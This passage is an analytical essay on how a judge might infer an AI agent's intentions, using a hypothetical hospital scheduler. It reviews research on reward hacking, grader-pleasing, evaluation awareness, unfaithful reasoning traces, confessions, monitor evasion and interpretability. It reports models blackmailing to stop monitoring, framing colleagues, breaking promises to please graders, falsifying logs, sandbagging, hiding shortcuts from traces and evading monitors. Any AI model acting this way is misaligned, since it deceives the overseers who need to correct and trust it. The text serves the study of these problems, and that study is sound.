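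Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that honest solutions failed, and hinted at ways to cheat. They tested whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Learning to cheat made the model behave worse on these and other tests. When told that cheating was acceptable, it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But they acknowledge that another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

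The researchers also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents saying so. This seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and maintained its view when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A belief that a model states and defends may therefore have little effect on what it learns next, or the opposite of the intended effect.

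Inoculation can also hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, with an instruction that it was a malicious assistant. Without such an instruction, the model mostly behaved well on standard questions, but it sometimes gave harmful answers when given an innocent instruction, such as that it was a direct and honest assistant. The models in these experiments learned by imitating examples, not from rewards. The effect was often weaker when a model trained on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

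In a study of reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on conversations removed a model's misbehaviour from conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A hospital that checked its AI scheduler only by chatting with it could easily miss misbehaviour that occurs when the system is scheduling.

### Aiming at the grader

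The hypothesis that an agent only wants to please its grader may sound far-fetched, but there is now direct evidence for something like it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, start from the problem of ambiguity. A model that serves its developer and a model that pleases its grader will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. So the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader:

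1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish the task only by using it.

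They did this with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model taken during capabilities training, before any safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model seems to have become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

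The researchers had first tried the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified whom or what each model was trained to please, though it did less well with the model trained to please users. Jose and Stastny's results show that invented documents are somewhat unreliable, so a small difference between two copies might only mean that the documents failed to instill the new belief. The gap between 87% and 9% is much harder to explain that way.

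The experiment doesn't establish why the late snapshot sided with the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want approval for its own sake or seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. While a grader is present, both kinds of model do what they think it rewards.

### Awareness of being tested

If a system aims to please whoever is grading it, its behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against covert action, meaning misbehaviour that a model conceals. Less covert action in tests after the training could therefore mean that a model had better aims or had become better at recognising tests.

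Researchers edited a model's reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that this changed the rate of covert action. Højmark and colleagues add that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. So some of the improvement may have depended on the model thinking it was being checked.

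In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published a follow-up that looked at where this awareness comes from. At the start of o3's capabilities training, the model remarked that it was being tested in 2% of alignment tests. By the end it did so in 20.6%, even though the training contained no alignment tests. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, a late snapshot from this stage misbehaved 95.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The difference reflects everything OpenAI did to the model in between, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training against covert action alone.

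Even such a large improvement is ambiguous. In the same test, the share of cases in which the model reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or just not to mention the oversight. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of cases with this kind of reasoning hardly fell (from 62.1% to 58.3%). In another test, which tempted the model to underperform deliberately, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

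In the hospital example, the agent's behavior is weaker evidence of its aims if it suspects that the referral letter is a test of whether it protects patients. An agent that pleases the grader then has a 0.9 chance of keeping the appointment, up from 0.1, which is the same as the chance for an agent that protects patients. If the judge sees the agent keep the appointment, her probabilities become 0.43 for protecting patients, 0.43 for pleasing the grader and 0.14 for following the rule, so she can no longer tell the first two apart, which is the distinction she most needs to make.

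A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found that each model's activations distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it thought it was being tested. "Awareness" may be too strong a word, since the tests included questions about honesty that simply look different from everyday chat. But the problem is serious enough that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often, according to Heidari and colleagues.

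Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites work on open models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on the answers. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the suspicion may be hard to avoid because nobody yet uses these models in many of the dangerous situations that evaluators want to simulate, so a model has good reason to doubt that those situations are real. A hospital has less of this problem because its agent moves appointments all day in normal use.

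*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a system might behave better in tests. A fragile system's good behaviour happens to depend on features that the tests share, while a strategic system behaves well in tests because that serves some other objective. The paper argues that behaviour within the tests isn't enough to determine which kind a system is. The difference matters a lot when assigning blame, because a fragile system is like a clerk who has practised only on tidy records, while a strategic one is like a clerk who is careful only when the manager is watching.

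### From a standing aim to an intention

Even if all this evidence were favorable and the judge were confident that the agent generally protects patients, she would have learned only about a disposition, while Sliwa's account requires a present-directed intention. People with good dispositions often fail to form the right intention, like the man who rides past the bookstore on automatic pilot.

Dispositions in trained systems can also depend heavily on context. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because the same model might try to satisfy users in conversation and think about graders when it works as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its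 answers were harmful when the trip was a fishing trip. A description of the model's general aims would not have revealed this, and a hospital calendar could contain similar triggers that nobody knows about.

The judge also knows that the agent cancelled the appointment, which the developers didn't know during training. Suppose she starts with the 0.69 probability that the agent aims to protect patients, and thinks that an agent with this aim forms an intention to keep any given urgent appointment 80% of the time. Ignoring the chance that an agent with another aim would form the same intention, the probability that this agent had it is about 0.55. If agents that intend to keep an appointment cancel it only 5% of the time, and agents without the intention cancel half the time, the cancellation lowers that probability to about 0.11.

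This is Sliwa's inference from a wrong to a missing intention, expressed in numbers. The agent's good record still matters, as a plea that an act was "out of character" does for a person, because the probability would be even lower without it. But the record doesn't excuse the wrong. Evidence about the run itself would raise the probability again, such as a log showing that a software fault had dropped the agent's mark, as in version 3.

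## Testing for the intention in behaviour

To investigate why the agent cancelled, the judge can change the circumstances and see whether it still cancels, since neither its training nor the cancellation itself shows the reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. If she still watered them, she probably had another reason, such as wanting to spend half an hour in the garden.

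### Taking away the reason

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition, together with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner. They describe an agent by how likely it thinks each result of an act is and how much it values each result, and they assume that it picks the act with the highest value on average. To find out whether it acted for the sake of some outcome, you go through these steps:

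1. Choose the alternatives, meaning the acts you will compare with what the agent did.
2. Suppose that the outcome will be exactly what the agent's act would have made it, whichever act the agent chooses.
3. Work out whether one of the alternatives is now at least as good for the agent. If it is, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome.
4. If fixing one outcome doesn't have this effect, fix several together, and leave out any that make no difference.

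The last step handles agents with more than one reason. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. If Louis only wants Rufus dead, he would not risk prison if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant the bomb if it couldn't harm Sibella. So he intends Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect. Suppose instead that he wants both of them dead and thinks either death is worth the risk. He would still plant the bomb if he knew that one of them would die anyway, but he would have no reason to if he knew that both would, so he intends both deaths.

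Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that, of the possible results, the agent intends the one it values most. Ward and colleagues found a problem with this. A program that recommends videos might earn a reward when the user keeps watching. Its best result might be a user who falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, and doesn't intend the viewing that it brings about by choosing videos well. Ward and colleagues correct this by holding an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice affects it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another act would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. They prove that, on their definition, an agent never intends something it believes it can't influence. If some patients cancel their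 own appointments, for example, the hospital's agent doesn't intend those cancellations, however much they help with the list.

### Cancelling for the list or for the harm

In version 2 of the hospital case, the agent read the label "urgent" and cancelled the appointment anyway. Suppose the list had already been as short as the hospital wanted. If the agent would then have left the appointment in place, it cancelled in order to shorten the list.

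Now suppose the list is as long as before, but the patient will get worse whatever the agent does, because the only surgeon who could treat her is ill. An agent that cancels to shorten the list will still cancel, since her slot is as useful as ever, but one that cancels to hurt her no longer has a reason to. So if the agent would keep the appointment when the list is short, but cancel it when she will get worse anyway, it intended the shorter list and at most foresaw the harm.

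The result can depend on how finely you divide up what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If you treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, because she would have pulled it even if he were going to survive. If you treat them as one event, she intends his death. They think it's right to treat them as one event if she can't imagine the man surviving the collision. Similarly, the agent in version 2 intends the patient to lose her slot, since that is how the list gets shorter. Whether it also intends her to get worse depends on whether it represents losing the slot and getting worse as separate events.

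An agent that foresaw the harm but didn't intend it is still not excused on Sliwa's account, which requires an adequate intention. The agent in version 2 didn't have one. The law also sometimes treats a side effect as intended. For example, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance has murdered the passengers, even if he didn't want them to die. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave this "indirect" intent out of their definition, which covers only results that the agent wanted.

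The simple optimiser in version 4 also stops cancelling once the list can't get any shorter, so by the same reasoning it intends a short list. Ward and colleagues accept that this behavioural test applies to very many kinds of systems, and they think it is more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. The test can show what behaviour is directed at, but a system can pass it without having a plan it would stick to if a better option appeared.

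### Trying the test on real systems

Nobody can look up what a trained system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it changes what it does when that outcome is guaranteed in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. No real system fits this description exactly, but some may come close.

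Ward and colleagues first applied it to the CoinRun agents. Agents that had learned to run to the end of the level did so even when the coin was right in front of them, so they weren't running there to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course. Ward and colleagues note that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes, so the result for the first group shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

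Ward and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model had intended him to get help. In another conversation, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when he mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get him to say "monkey" first.

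The banana conversations are fairly convincing because the apple provides a comparison. If any mention of fruit had stopped the hints, the model might just have been reacting to a change of wording. The aspirin conversation has no such comparison, and news of an ambulance also changes what counts as good advice. All these conversations are demonstrations, with no figures for how often the model would respond the same way.

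In one demonstration that went wrong, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once he said he already knew how. One explanation is that the extra sentence made the model recognise what it was translating. Ward and colleagues also consider that the model may have recognised this from the start, and that the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. In that case it may have intended to instruct him after all. A sentence meant to fix one outcome can easily also change what the model recognises or how it weighs its goals, and the judge will have the same problem with every note she adds to a patient's record.

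### Would it drop the precaution?

Avoiding harm is also an outcome, so the judge can use the same test to check whether the agent intends it. Suppose that before the agent frees a slot, it messages the referring doctor to ask whether the patient can wait, which slows down the work on the list. If the agent does this to protect patients, it should stop when there is nothing to protect them from. So the judge gives it the case of a patient who has already been treated at another hospital, and checks whether it still messages the doctor.

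If it doesn't, its precaution depended on something about the patient. But it might have been worried about complaints, and a patient who has had her treatment is unlikely to complain. The judge therefore needs to make other changes, one at a time. She could withdraw the hospital's rule about asking doctors, or choose a patient who could come to harm but would never find out that she had lost a slot. The agent would probably respond as follows, depending on its reason for asking:

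| Reason for asking the doctor | Patient already treated elsewhere | Hospital withdraws the rule | Patient would never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect patients | Stops asking | Still asks | Still asks |
| To follow the rule | Still asks | Stops asking | Still asks |
| To avoid complaints | Stops asking | Still asks | Stops asking |
| Out of habit | Still asks | Still asks | Still asks |

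This is more than the training record could provide, because an agent that protects patients and one that follows the rule looked the same in that record. But the table has only four rows, and the judge can rule out only the reasons she has thought of.

She also learns more from an agent that stops asking than from one that carries on. An agent might carry on because it doesn't trust the note about the other hospital, or because asking has no downside for it. It might also be following a policy that it doesn't reconsider every time, as Bratman would expect of someone with a settled intention. A careful driver who wears her seat belt to avoid injury may still put it on to move the car a few metres across an empty yard.

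The intention you infer from an action depends on which alternatives you compare it with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10, his shoes at 10.5 and the bother of a rescue at minus 1. Saving two people is therefore worth 8.5 to him and saving one is worth 9, so he saves one. If you compare this only with doing nothing, he seems to have acted just to save a life, because doing nothing would also have kept his shoes clean. You have to compare it with saving two people to see that he was also protecting his shoes, because he would have saved both people if his shoes had been safe.

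The same thing happens when the agent frees a routine patient's slot and leaves the urgent one alone. If we compare this with doing nothing, the agent seems to have acted only to shorten the list, since doing nothing would also have spared the urgent patient. But if cancelling the urgent appointment would have shortened the list more, and the agent would have cancelled it had that been harmless, then the agent was avoiding the harm. An intention to avoid harm limits the agent's other plans, so it shows in behaviour only when the agent turns down something it would otherwise have done.

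### How much difference the agent made

Instead of changing the circumstances, the judge can compare the risk the agent took with the risks it could have taken. Suppose that the most careful way of handling the list would have given a patient a 0.02 chance of serious harm, and the most dangerous way a 0.42 chance. The way the agent handled it gave her a chance of 0.06. (These figures are invented.)

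Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use such differences to define a *degree of blameworthiness*. For each alternative, you take the amount by which the agent's act made the harm more likely, counting it as zero if the act made the harm less likely. You then reduce this amount if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

degree of blameworthiness = increase in risk × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

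The final figure is the highest that any alternative gives. The judge chooses N, which must be greater than the cost of the costliest act. The larger N is, the less the cost matters. Leaving costs aside, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. If it had chosen the most dangerous way, the figure would be 0.40. If the careful way had then been its only alternative and would have cost it one unit more, setting N at 5 would lower the figure to 0.32.

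The discount exists because we don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person. It also reduces the blame of Dudley, the grocer who fired an employee because gangsters threatened to beat him up, simply because refusing would have been so bad for him. Sliwa's account doesn't seem to reduce Dudley's blame for this reason.

A judge can use probabilities other than the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug, honestly believing it is safe for his patient, but was too lazy to read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. In version 1 of the hospital case, the record wrongly said "routine", so cancelling appeared to carry little risk. If the record also contained a letter describing the urgent condition, and the agent could easily have opened it, the judge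 should use the higher risk the agent would have seen after reading the letter.

This figure does not depend on intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that someone who diverts a trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, though she meant only to save the five. They also discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a man poisons someone's drink, unaware that a third person would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot the victim. If that persuasion was certain to work, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, even though he intended to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and compare him to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway.

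The figure is a sensible measure of how much difference the agent made, but blame can't depend on that alone. Suppose the urgent patient was going to get worse anyway, and the agent cancelled her appointment to hurt her. The agent would score zero for her decline, but its aim would still be a good reason to take it off the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the degree of blameworthiness as one of three ingredients of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

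### Where the agent stands in its range

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use the same three probabilities as evidence of intention. Their *intention quotient* measures how far up its available range the agent's risk lies:

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The hospital agent's quotient is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.42 − 0.02) = 0.10, on a scale from 0 for an agent doing everything it could to prevent the harm to 1 for an agent doing everything it could to cause it. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the agent was acting towards the outcome, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it wasn't.

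They also require the range itself, which they call the *scope of agency*, to be at least 0.5, because an agent's choice is weak evidence of its intention if nothing it did could have made much difference. The hospital agent's range is only 0.40, so the conclusion would be "not enough evidence" despite its low quotient. The next step is to consider similar situations. Suppose that in a busier week the lowest risk was again 0.02, the highest was 0.82 and the agent's was 0.10. Its quotient is again 0.10, and the average range across the two situations is 0.60, which is enough to conclude that it wasn't acting towards the harm.

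Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. In the collision itself, the car's quotient was 0.73, but its range was only 0.18 because it could do little to change what happened. They then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the range to 0.50, which they took as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. A different driving program had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention. A third program's quotient was still 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so they reached no conclusion.

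Unlike the removal test, the quotient doesn't separate intended harm from foreseen harm. Once the agent in version 2 had read the label, it could keep the appointment, with a risk of 0.02, or cancel it, with a risk of 0.42. It cancelled, so its quotient for that decision is 1, the same as for an agent that wanted to hurt the patient. Looking at more situations helps only if the agent can shorten the list in some of them without hurting anyone.

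A more serious limitation is that the quotient can't distinguish an agent that is trying to avoid harm from one that just isn't trying to cause it. The patient's chance of escaping harm ranged from 0.58 to 0.98, and the agent gave her 0.94, nine tenths of the way up that range. This gives the agent a quotient of 0.90 for avoiding the harm, but that number follows automatically from its quotient of 0.10 for causing it.

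An agent can easily keep the risk low for an unrelated reason. Suppose it avoids cancelling Tuesday bookings because they take more steps to cancel, and the cancer clinic happens to be on Tuesdays. Its quotient will be excellent every week until the clinic moves to Thursdays, so repeating the test before then won't reveal the problem. Chance is less of a problem, because repetition helps rule it out. An agent that tossed a coin between the safest and the most dangerous option would look careful half the time, but ten times in a row only about once in a thousand.

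In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops the measure further and explains why an agent that intends something may still fall short of the best possible score. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment. Any of these could explain why an agent that intends to protect patients scores 0.10 for harm instead of 0.

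The thesis adds a test of commitment. An agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while the goal is still achievable but not yet practically certain. This comes closer to the stability that Bratman expects of an intention, and makes it harder for an agent to redeem itself at the last moment. Cano Córdoba describes an agent that heads for an outcome and turns aside only near the end, which he considers too late to exonerate it. A scheduler that starts looking for a new slot after giving away the urgent one is in a similar position.

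All these calculations need an accurate model of everything relevant that could happen. Even the simulated street had about 120,000 possible states. Nobody has such a model of a hospital, so the 0.02 and the 0.42 would be estimates. The judge would also have to decide which ways of handling the list to include. If she included a scheduler that never cancels anything, the lowest risk might fall, and the agent's quotient would then rise even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

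### Scoring the capacity to intend

A recent proposal measures how far a system behaves like something with intentions, whatever they are. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, call it the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators give a system planning problems, tasks with several tools, and interruptions, and then score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

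- **Purpose:** it keeps to a stable objective.
- **Foresight:** it anticipates the later consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts things on its own, beyond following the prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it persists over time and through disturbances.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end.

The overall score is the plain average. Scores below 1 put a system at level 0, and level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3, and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level. Their only worked example is an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts for a lawyer, which they score at about 3.0. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system might fake intention during the evaluation.

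The score bears on whether a system could have intentions, but it doesn't measure whether the system had a good one. A scheduler that protects patients and one that ruthlessly shortens the list could both reach level 4. The average can also hide a low score on foresight, the dimension that matters most for avoiding harm. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2 and reaches level 3. It couldn't intend to spare a patient the consequences of a cancellation, because it doesn't anticipate any.

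Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers can reduce a system's level by limiting its memory, its planning or its freedom to act unprompted. These limits may well make the system easier to supervise, but they could also remove its ability to avoid doing wrong. An agent needs some foresight to notice that a cancellation is dangerous, and some initiative to ask the doctor about it.

### What the agent thinks is happening

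All of these tests can give the wrong answer if the judge misunderstands what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example that Halpern and Ward discuss, a man on his way to kill his uncle gets so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. A judge who assumed he had recognised the pedestrian would wrongly conclude that he did.

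We could make the same mistake about the agent in version 1. Cancelling raised the patient's risk from 0.02 to 0.42 if we calculate from her real condition, which puts the agent at the very top of its range, but it made almost no difference if we calculate from the label the agent read. The removal test has this problem too. If the agent keeps writing to the doctor about a patient who has already had her treatment, it may not have understood the note. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the lack of knowledge about an agent's beliefs an intrinsic limitation, and partly for this reason they claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention.

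The agent may also realise that someone is testing it, and then behave as it thinks the tester wants. A note that rules out all possibility of harm is unusual enough to make the agent suspicious. The hospital can partly avoid this by searching its logs for patients who really were treated elsewhere, and checking whether the agent still asked about them. Those patients will also differ from the others in other ways, such as having longer records, so the comparison is less controlled than a staged one.

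If the agent is a language model, the judge can restore the text it had just before the cancellation, change one line, and run the model a hundred times, which is impossible with a human clerk. This deals with luck quite well and keeps the test close to the moment that matters on Sliwa's account, but it shows only what the agent tends to do at that point. If the agent asks the doctor in 80 runs and cancels without asking in 20, the judge knows a good deal about it, but not what led it to cancel on the day the patient lost her appointment.

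## Reasoning traces, self-reports and internal states as evidence

Some evidence comes from the run in which the agent cancelled the patient's appointment. If the hospital kept the agent's reasoning trace, the judge can read what the agent wrote just before it cancelled. She can also ask the agent why it did so. If the hospital kept all the text the model processed, an engineer with access to the weights can run that text through the model again and recover the activations from the moment of the cancellation. This evidence bears more directly on the agent's present-directed intention than its training record does, but it can still mislead.

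### What a trace leaves out

If the trace in version 2 reads "Marked urgent. Cancelling gets the list to target. Cancel.", the judge would learn that the agent had registered the label but wrote nothing that treated it as a reason to stop. If the agent instead writes "keep this one, try Thursday" and then searches Thursday's bookings, the written plan is guiding its conduct much as an intention would.

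But a model's trace may leave out what caused its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a complete trace would include it. In these cases, the hint appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of those from DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to use it almost every time, but on most of the tasks it appeared in less than 2% of their traces.

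These figures probably understate how reliable traces are for long tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Rearranging a week of bookings takes many steps, and a model that can't keep track of them all in its activations has to write some of them down. Cancelling one appointment is more like copying a hinted answer, so the trace may not show a judge why the model did it.

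Traces may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace. Astra is also better at controlling what the trace contains. Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol on this ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

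The decline also appears outside tests that encourage evasion. Astra's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model) describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the traces, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the card in which OpenAI reports that its standard tests show the decrease too. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all.

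OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a clean trace is weaker evidence of good behaviour with a model like Astra than it was with Sol. OpenAI's internal monitoring reads traces, and if the monitor in this simulation did too, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that left no sign in the trace.

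An agent can also write a good intention in its trace without having it. After taking the cancellation into account, the judge had put the probability that the agent intended to keep the appointment at about 0.11. Suppose she then finds "keep this one" in the trace. If agents with the intention write something like this 70% of the time, and agents without it 5% of the time, the probability rises to 0.63. If agents without it write such things 35% of the time, because training has taught them to sound careful, it rises only to 0.20. She can test whether the sentence affected what followed by deleting it and letting the model continue from there, though this test has the same limits as the other counterfactual tests.

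### Asking the model afterwards

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to make models' reports about themselves more trustworthy. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a *confession* when asked. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and gets more reward if it admits to it.

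In one test, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, which fooled a weak grader. In its confession, the model admitted that it hadn't kept to the counts. As training went on, the answers fooled the grader more often, but the confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest this happened because it is easier to show how you cheated than to maintain an elaborate lie.

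On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI adds that almost all of these failures came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So a confession is least reliable from an agent like careless Jones, who never noticed the danger, or a scheduler that can't confess to ignoring a referral letter because it overlooked it.

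A model can also confess to an act and leave out the reason. Barak and colleagues gave a model a test and warned it that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After newer confession training, the model seemed to confess less often to deliberately failing this test. When the researchers read the cases, they found that it had mostly admitted to submitting wrong answers but hadn't explicitly said that it did so to stay under the limit. Similarly, the scheduler might admit that it cancelled an urgent appointment without saying whether it did so to shorten the list. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with traces as evidence of whether a hint or a bias had influenced a model, and in many cases the traces were better. They suggest that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out something nobody thought to ask about.

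A later report may not describe a past intention at all. A clerk who explains a cancellation a week later may remember her reason, or she may be working out what it must have been. Barak and colleagues point out that a model, unlike the clerk, can draw on the activations from its original work while it confesses, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps, and propose testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own transcripts than about another model's. The hospital would lose this advantage if it had updated the scheduler since the cancellation, because the new model would be explaining what a different one had done.

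*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides some evidence that models can report an earlier state. The researchers adapted the earlier experiments on whether a model notices a concept inserted into its activations. When they inserted "lightning" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was processing the question, the model usually reported lightning when it came to answer, and didn't produce the word before then. Disabling a small set of components that carry such content from earlier in a text to later reduced the highest rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling the same number of random components caused no such fall. So these reports depended on information from earlier in the run.

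In other experiments, the model's words followed its current internal state or justified text already in its answer. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced its representation of soccer with one of rugby, it reported that it had thought of rugby. They also made it begin some answers by choosing an option it had previously rejected, such as one side of a choice between animal welfare and cheap food. In 88% of these cases, it then argued for that option. A model can therefore fluently defend a choice it didn't make. The judge should treat the scheduler's explanation as testimony, and give it more weight where it mentions details she can check. If the scheduler says it relied on a particular letter, she can check the log to see whether it opened the letter before cancelling.

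### Reading the activations

One way researchers look for internal signs of an intention is to train a probe on activations from texts in which a model breaks a rule and from similar texts in which it doesn't. This works only for differences that somebody has thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of recurring patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these patterns *features* and name each one after the texts in which it is most active. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, lists features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The names are people's interpretations, so a feature called "guilt" might respond to guilt about the model's own conduct, guilt in a novel, or both.

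Gurnee and colleagues introduced another method, the *Jacobian lens*, which finds concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does. It works like this:

1. At a given layer of the model, calculate how a tiny change in the activations would change what the model writes, at that point or later.
2. Average the result over a thousand texts. This removes whatever is peculiar to one text and leaves a general tendency to make the model say certain words.
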